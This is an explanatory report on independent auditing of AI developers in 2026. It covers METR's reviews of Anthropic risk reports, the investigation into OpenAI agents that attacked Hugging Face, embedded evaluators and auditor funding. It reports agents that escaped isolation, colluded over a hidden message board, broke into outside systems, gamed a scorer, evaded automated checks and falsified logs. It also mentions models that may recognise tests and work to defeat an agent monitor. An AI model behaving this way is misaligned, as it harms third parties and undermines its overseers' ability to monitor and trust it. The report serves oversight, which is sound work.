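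Ajeya Cotra, who helped lead the project, has since questioned whether auditing is the right aim. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), a post giving her own views, she argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify cleanly. She thinks outsiders should mostly produce new evidence and publish enough of it for other scientists to reach their own conclusions. On that view, the pilot's new tests were worth more than any checking it did. But her standard is also hard to meet, especially when a company has the right to redact its own information.

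### Checking a developer's own argument

METR has also reviewed risk reports that Anthropic wrote about itself. In this kind of review, the developer argues that a risk is low, and the reviewer checks the argument for errors and gaps. This gives the reviewer a definite claim to test, which Cotra finds lacking elsewhere, but it also lets the developer choose the question and most of the evidence.

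In March 2026, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, after reading an unredacted version and other material. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. However, it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed most with Anthropic about the alignment tests, which the model might have recognised as tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

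Anthropic sent METR a revised version on 3 March, and METR expected the public report to change in similar ways. METR published a separate review of each version and recommended that readers use the review of the original. This is sensible because a reader who saw only the review of the corrected report would not know what had needed correcting.

The May review was harsher. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up AI research well before automating all of it. Anthropic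 was again expected to revise the report, and METR reviewed the anticipated changes in a second document.

METR accepted the conclusion but judged the evidence inadequate to establish it. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the original report alone. It agreed because more evidence had emerged since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Weeks of public use without a major incident had also given the March reviewers some confidence.

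Reviewing a model late allows this kind of hindsight, which is an advantage, but Anthropic did not have that evidence when it made its decision. The two reviews therefore support the claim that the risk was low much more strongly than they support the claim that Anthropic had good grounds for thinking so at the time. An auditor of the company's decisions would care more about the second claim, because the next model may not be as harmless.

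The reviews also did not examine some of the underlying evidence. Anthropic's argument in the May case relied substantially on internal test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey. Anthropic kept this material out of its report, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that METR did not assess whether it was right to do so.

Two further reviews, both of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, show how much a review depends on what the reviewer can see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept all their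 conclusions.

For the section on automated research, METR had extensive internal data as well as the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

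Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public report in August described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. In private, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was not false, but it conveyed more confidence than Anthropic had, which nobody could have discovered by testing a model.

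### The second round

METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026. It does not appear to have published a second report by early November, and in the autumn the risk assessments listed in its *Featured Research* included only the first. METR may still be working on one. The pilot's report came out nine weeks after the review period ended, so a review of the last months of 2026 might not be public until 2027.

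The closest thing to a successor, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers only Anthropic and assesses how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and about 15 staff interviews. The interviews' predefined scope excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a small amount of other relevant information.

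METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is that benchmark scores grew 1.9 times as fast. Staff accounts pointed the same way but were hard to interpret. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the best internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If Anthropic as a whole was improving its models only twice as fast, either those estimates were far too high or most of the extra work made little difference to the models.

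The assessment also publicly disclosed three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October, though METR could list only the models that Anthropic had told it about.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. The findings did depend on it. The full report was about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR shared its highest-level conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, which they would not know if the redactions had been undisclosed.

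Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason, and it applies more strongly here than in most safety reviews because the evidence concerned research methods. But it also serves Anthropic's commercial interests against its rivals, and an outsider can't tell which redactions the safety argument covers. McCandlish said Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of its speed of progress, including where it stood against its safety policy.

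Anthropic's later arrangement with METR, announced in October 2026, has stricter terms for the company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the contents. McCandlish says the November assessment began well before this arrangement and is separate from it.

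The new terms would fix many of the pilot's weaknesses, but only at one company. They would also make more frequent reports possible. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. That schedule seems more suitable, since METR expected its verdict to weaken within months. But the October terms put model architecture off limits, along with customer data and legally privileged information. METR's case that monitors could rely on written reasoning had depended on what companies told it about architecture. Unless Anthropic keeps providing that information separately, METR's embedded staff could see far more of the company than METR saw in the pilot and still have less evidence on whether monitors can rely on written reasoning.

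## How an investigation after an incident works

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About a week later, on 28 July, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, a post on how outsiders should investigate this kind of event. A propensity is what a model tends to do, rather than what it is able to do.

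The framework, as summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, would have companies routinely log such incidents and investigate the most serious in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them closely. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions.

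Under the framework, investigators should find out which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning changed as events unfolded. They should also ask whether the agents deceived people, colluded, or would have done something worse in other circumstances. Finally, they should establish whether particular reinforcement-learning runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would remove its cause. The cause matters because misbehaviour learned across many training environments is much harder to fix than misbehaviour with a single faulty source.

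METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or the software environments in which the agents worked, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data with an AI classifier for earlier cases. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers leave out part of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. These would give the best evidence of cause but require repeating some of the training. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and says a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

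### The Hugging Face attack

From 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of these agents found a shared place to leave messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks with no valid solution and were looking for a way to fool the program that would score them. The attacking agents obtained private database records and code before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

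### What OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. The agreement listed seven questions.

| Question | What the investigators found |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and were they in use or only for testing? | About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model |
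| What instructions did the agents have? | ExploitGym tasks that allowed only the specified flaw, and later requests from other agents |
| What were the key actions, in order? | A timeline from an earlier security breach on 26 June to the end of the attack on 13 July |
| How did the agents' reasoning develop? | Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and sometimes expressed ethical doubts, but this rarely stopped them |
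| Did they try to conceal their actions? | They often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but very rarely about hiding from people |
| Did they collaborate? | Yes, they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files and divided up the work |
| Did the test contribute to the behaviour? | Yes, because an estimated 30 to 40% of its targets have no solution through the specified flaw, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat |

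METR says that the first six questions closely match ones in its framework and that OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out three of the framework's topics: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and could be corrected. The only remaining question about causes was therefore about the test. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.

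OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It said that 26 June was when a model first gained administrator access to the system later used for messages, and 13 July was when the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. This period leaves out a lot. By OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they kept compromising OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July.

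Almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. At METR's request, OpenAI supplied one from 26 June, in which an agent discovers that other agents are already exchanging messages. The practice therefore began before the period under investigation, and the investigators had no way to find out how.

They also could not run the internal model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. They therefore could not try the most obvious experiment on the seventh question, which is to give the model similar tasks that all have valid solutions and see whether it still cheats. So METR's explanation of how ExploitGym contributed is plausible and fits the transcripts, but remains untested.

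### How two more visits changed the evidence

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited the three investigators back twice. They spent six days on its premises in total and left most of the reading to AI agents.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message records | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000 entries, then all 1.2 million | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
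| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million entries | A better picture of the agents' reasoning, but most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million entries | Nearly complete for the main message board |

There are many more entries than messages because agents split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. METR received the full set late on the last day of the first visit and had little time to study it.

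OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the break-in. That is a sensible way to start, but it favours the parts of an incident the company already understands. On 3 August METR proposed a broader collection. OpenAI said this would take substantial extra time, and METR agreed to keep using the existing set if its report could state the limitations clearly.

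During the second visit, the investigators tested how complete the transcripts were. They took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI later searched more closely and traced six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some misses, OpenAI estimated that the investigators had seen roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

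OpenAI responded by collecting a much larger set, using a simple search for agents that had interacted with the main board. On the third visit the investigators drew another 100 messages:

- For 93, they found the exact action that wrote the message.
- For another six, they found the agent responsible, or an agent whose script had probably posted the message, but not the exact action.
- For one, they found no author.

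METR concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board. The sample supports a figure of 95% but not much higher. If the missing agents had written 4.7% of the messages, a random sample of 100 would still have had a 5% chance of including at most one of theirs. METR estimated that it could read only a bit over 90% of the activity, because some transcripts ended early and others had lost material when the agents' software environments were reset.

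Negative findings depend heavily on this kind of check. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person to what was happening, and the agent did not try to do so in any of them. That result would have meant little if 70% of the activity had been missing.

Tracing messages is a good test because it compares two sets of records. To hide an agent completely, OpenAI would have had to remove both the agent's transcript and its messages. But the test would not detect an agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting on the main board. It also relied on OpenAI for both sets of records. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction.

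The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct in the time available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw the time, such as in a website's reply. To test the method, they hid known times and estimated them from the others. Across about 139,000 tests, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes, although the worst was about nine hours off. OpenAI also looked up exact times for 20 actions, and METR's estimates were within a few minutes of them. Logging the time of every action would make such estimates unnecessary.

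The larger dataset changed both METR's findings and its confidence in them. Before the third visit, METR was very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. Afterwards it could trace who wrote and read many of the messages, and put the agents' large joint projects in order. It also found evidence that an earlier search for deception had missed. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, apparently in small tests, so investigators cannot rely on a log if the agent it describes could have interfered with it. METR argues in a 6 October post, listed in its *Updates*, that developers should protect the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure.

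### Whether the investigation was independent

OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could describe the broad scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the internal model was trained and used. In its redaction statement, METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions.

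OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and METR made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. The two organisations published separate reports on 26 August. METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not set out to confirm its claims, so the shared publication date does not imply that METR endorsed it.

Critics argue that an investigation on these terms was not independent. OpenAI chose the dates, limited the questions, supplied the data and could redact the result. It can also decide whether to invite METR again, which gives METR a reason to avoid upsetting it. Some critics also say that when METR learned that agents were coordinating before the main period, it should have asked to include that activity and should have withdrawn if OpenAI refused. Others praise the investigators' work and blame only OpenAI.

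METR concedes that it knew a difficult experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. But it stands by its substantive claims. It adds that OpenAI answered questions openly, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and brought outsiders in while OpenAI's own investigation was under way. METR considers this an excellent precedent.

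The critics seem right that the scope was too narrow, because investigators who cannot ask how training produced the behaviour leave out what outsiders most need to know about the next model. The terms probably did less damage to the answers METR was allowed to give, because it still published the embarrassing finding that hundreds of agents had joined an attack they recognised as outside their task, and it explained how incomplete OpenAI's first datasets had been.

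It also corrected the public account of the motive. The Decoder had reported in July that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. METR found that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. They kept going because they expected the scorer to check how they had got the answers, although OpenAI was not running such a check. Locking away the answers would therefore not have removed their reason to attack. METR could hardly have discovered this without the agents' chains of thought.

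Outsiders have since examined one of the excluded topics. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents, and reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. They tested OpenAI's safeguards but did not examine how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training.

### The investigation at Anthropic

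The Anthropic incidents mentioned earlier also happened during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, stopped all such evaluations that day, and identified three incidents the next day. On 27 July it notified the affected organisations. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

That review missed an incident. It covered roughly 141,000 transcripts believed to involve internet access, but SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the review left out a separate batch of affected transcripts. A wider search found that an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system in January. At both companies, the developer's first selection of transcripts left out important evidence. Both omissions could have happened without bad faith, since a developer can easily overlook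 records when it does not yet know what happened. An outside investigator should therefore test any such selection, as METR did at OpenAI.

Anthropic took longer than OpenAI to settle terms with METR. When it disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July, it was already working with METR on a review that would include access to all transcripts, according to the news site The Record. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described the independent review as still being planned. Anthropic announced a signed agreement on 9 September.

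Anthropic's agreement looks better than OpenAI's in several ways. METR can read transcripts from outside the incident period, which should help it judge whether the incidents belong to a broader pattern. Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information with the investigators. The work was initially set to last eight weeks, and the two sides can agree to extend it.

METR does not appear to have published its findings by early November. Eight weeks from the announcement was 4 November, and METR may well need longer to write up the results and settle any redactions. The report on AI research that METR published on 5 November was separate, as The Indian Express points out. For now, the Anthropic investigation is evidence that a developer will agree to broader access, but not that broader access produces better answers.

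### How air-accident investigators do it

Some critics of the OpenAI investigation want the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has when it investigates a US plane crash. Airliners must carry recorders built to survive a crash. After an accident, the operator must preserve the wreckage, the recorders and other relevant records until the NTSB takes custody of them. The board's own specialists then extract the data.

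In the Hugging Face case, METR could not retrieve data directly from OpenAI's systems and had to request datasets that OpenAI assembled. Some evidence had also disappeared before anyone called in outsiders. On 5 July OpenAI began a security investigation into the system that agents had used for messages. The next day it replaced the system with a fresh copy, which OpenAI says erased everything agents had written there. The replacement may have been a sensible repair, but a duty to preserve evidence would have required OpenAI to save the messages first.

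The later messages survived, but OpenAI did not copy them until 20 July, after agents had obtained administrator access to the machines that held them. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages in any important way, but cannot rule it out.

When the NTSB investigates an air accident, it relies on technical experts from the manufacturers and airlines it invites to help, much as METR needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how the datasets had been built. The companies help establish the facts but do not take part in the board's analysis. They can submit proposed findings, which the board publishes with the rest of the evidence. By contrast, when OpenAI's comments led METR to change its emphasis or tone, readers could not see what had changed.

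Investigators publish their findings under rules set in advance. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main international treaty on civil aviation, calls for a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within 12 months. If the final report takes longer, the investigating country should issue a statement on each anniversary of the accident. Other countries involved normally get 60 days to comment on the draft. The investigators then either amend it or, if the commenting country wishes, attach the comments.

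Air-accident investigators also keep some material secret. The NTSB may not release cockpit recordings, although it can publish a transcript of the relevant parts. So secrecy alone does not make an investigation less independent. The important difference is that the law says what the NTSB must withhold and the board decides what is relevant, whereas OpenAI decided what METR had to leave out. Anthropic's agreement is closer to the aviation model on access, but METR still needs the company's consent to work there and further consent to extend the investigation.

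METR published its Hugging Face report 28 days after reaching an agreement with OpenAI, which is about the time Annex 13 allows for a preliminary report on a crash. Like a preliminary report, it established much of what happened, but METR could not explain where the behaviour came from. Aviation investigators would then keep working towards a final report on the causes. METR's framework also allows for a deeper investigation after a quick account of the facts, but its agreement with OpenAI covered only the seven questions.

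In a deeper investigation, investigators could also run the model again to see whether it fails in the same way, which is impossible with a wrecked aircraft. OpenAI says it encrypted the internal model, so the weights presumably still exist, and outsiders could test the model if OpenAI let them.

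## Who chooses and pays the auditors, and who controls what they publish

METR worked at OpenAI by invitation, so OpenAI could limit METR's questions about the Hugging Face attack and remove material from METR's report. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders a more lasting place inside their companies. By late November, both had appointed evaluators, whose terms vary.

### What the companies promised

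Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators on 12 September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's. Evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and talk directly to staff. They could then check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, and report incidents. Altman also promised "employee-like access". Reuters reports that Amodei wanted evaluators to be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

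This kind of access would let a retrospective auditor search the logs directly instead of relying on transcripts the company chose, as METR first had to do at OpenAI.

Anthropic made the first appointment on 18 September, choosing Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to test models and their safeguards and to assess alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. According to ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, the deal is not exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators. In October, Anthropic brought in METR, giving it the employee-level access described earlier. Anthropic acknowledged in September that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report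 it.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce is a research lab that studies and evaluates AI systems, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
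| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with restrictions on whom they talk to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | One run, though METR sets its own priorities within it |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results about models that are only used internally |
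| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | The main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Some of this work covers training, which the summer's investigation had to leave out. METR can now sample checkpoints, training transcripts and monitoring records from a major run. Apollo will assess whether training rewarded subversion and whether models attempted it during internal use.

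But the assessors have much less access than an employee does. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and it chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

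OpenAI replies that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, says the assessors will get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for safety claims. That may be true of the four chosen subjects, but thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that no assessor has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI links the programme to the White House accord on independent assessment, but thezvi suspects a retreat from Altman's stronger pledge. Whether he is right depends on what follows the pilots. Transluce and OpenAI already intend to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with wider access.

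### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Anthropic and Accenture became commercial partners nine months before Anthropic appointed Accenture as an evaluator. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group focused on Claude and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI, so it has a stake in Claude's reputation. A harsh report from Faculty, which Accenture owns, could damage a product that Accenture sells.

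On the day of Faculty's appointment, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter on the independence of embedded evaluators. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they said that frontier AI companies should not own or govern evaluators or do other significant business with them, and that payment should never depend on the findings. Reuters later counted over 200 signatories and reported that they also wanted broad access, control over findings and protection from retaliation.

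Accenture clearly seems to fail the condition on commercial business. Nobody has shown that its pay depends on what Faculty finds, or that Faculty has softened any findings. But a conflict of interest matters even if nobody has acted on it, because readers of a favourable report cannot tell whether the evaluator found few problems or understated them.

Anthropic has publicly addressed its payments to Accenture but apparently not the two companies' commercial partnership. It said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent, and that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. When reporters for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) asked about the conflict of interest, Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture referred them to the companies' press releases, which do not mention it. Marc Warner, Faculty's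 chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture announced a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI days before the one with Anthropic. Anthropic therefore could not have avoided the difficulty by swapping evaluators with OpenAI.

### Removing secrets and approving conclusions

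A developer with the right to approve an evaluator's report can prevent the evaluator from publishing a conclusion, while a right to redact lets it remove secrets. Suppose an evaluator finds that a monitor misses 40% of attacks because of a flaw in its design. Redacting the description of the flaw would protect the monitor from attackers, and the public would still learn that it misses 40% of attacks. With a right of approval, the developer could block that figure too.

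In October Reuters described private negotiations over these rights. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication and were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October. The sources attributed the demands to fear that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One said the measures under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

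Both companies disputed parts of this on the record. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. But it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while those evaluators learn how its models operate.

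That last statement is the most telling evidence in the dispute because it comes from Anthropic. A right to approve reports is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise of publication without editorial control, even if Anthropic means the right to be temporary. It also gives a new evaluator a reason to be agreeable, since Anthropic decides when the relationship is established enough to give up that right.

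Redaction can weaken a report too. A person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that information a company considers vital intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. If that information is redacted, outsiders may be able to read the evaluator's conclusion but not check it, as with METR's November assessment of Anthropic.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is meant to limit OpenAI's control over what Apollo publishes. According to the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The terms are stricter for what employees tell Apollo, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain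 how it limits the conclusions. The attestation rule guards against publishing office rumours as fact, but it also gives OpenAI control over the evidence that is hardest to get any other way.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. All three published accounts of what happened, and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) presents them alongside the company's account.

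Korbak, whose job was to talk to METR, says OpenAI told him orally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says he believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, and he denies having shared any. Wang says OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

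OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired each broke clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders say an internal investigation found a "significant breach of trust" that the researchers' public letter does not fully describe. They deny dismissing anyone for raising concerns and say they value close work with independent safety organisations.

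Outsiders cannot settle this dispute from what the two sides have published. OpenAI has not said which information the researchers mishandled, and METR declined to comment. A company can have good reason to dismiss an employee who leaks secrets, and it may owe that employee some privacy about the details. One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals to cut off METR. That has not happened, since METR is among the November assessors.

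They also feared that colleagues would stop talking to outsiders. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, because employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe. Auditors rely on these conversations to learn which records to ask for. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell an assessor, without discussing the three cases.

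### Who should pay

An auditor chosen and paid by the company under review has a reason to be lenient. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and failed to act on signs of fraud. But changing who pays removes only some of an auditor's reasons to please a company.

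| Who pays | Incentive this removes | Incentive it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company | None, although a fixed fee at least avoids rewarding a favourable finding | Fear of losing the next contract, or other business |
| Philanthropy | Fear of losing the company's fee | The need for continued access, and a wish to please donors |
| A levy or pooled fund | Fear that one company will stop paying | The need for access, and deference to the industry if it runs the fund |
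| Insurers | Some of the reward for leniency, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk it covers | Neglect of harms that will never lead to a claim |
| Government | Commercial dependence on the company | Political pressure, including a wish to protect a national industry or a supplier |

Philanthropy can replace payment from AI companies, but it doesn't remove every conflict of interest. METR takes no payment from AI companies or their executives, yet it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, also question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. An unpaid evaluator may also lack full control over what it publishes. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from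 going rogue* reports that METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary, with METR approving the final version.

Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropic money too scarce and unpredictable, and propose a pooled fund instead. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the spending levels they used. The fund would select and pay the assessors. By the cost estimates given earlier, even $10 million could cover a year of high-assurance auditing at one company. Anthropic's planned investment with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, so a lack of money is a poor reason for developers to keep choosing their own evaluators.

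They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, could start the fund and an independent non-profit could run it. The non-profit's independence is essential because if the companies could jointly replace the fund's managers, an assessor would still have reason to avoid offending the industry as a whole.

Insurance has a long history in safety inspection. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the inspection bodies now known as TÜV. An AI insurer could offer cheaper cover to developers that pass a credible audit. But the worst AI accidents might be too large for any insurer to pay for, unlike boiler explosions, which were frequent and local enough to price. Koivula and Tlaie add that insurance would need strong liability law, because a developer that doesn't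 expect to pay for harm has little reason to insure against it.

### What experiments and financial audits show about payment

The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For 233 plants picked at random, the researchers changed the rules:

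1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the auditor's readings.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

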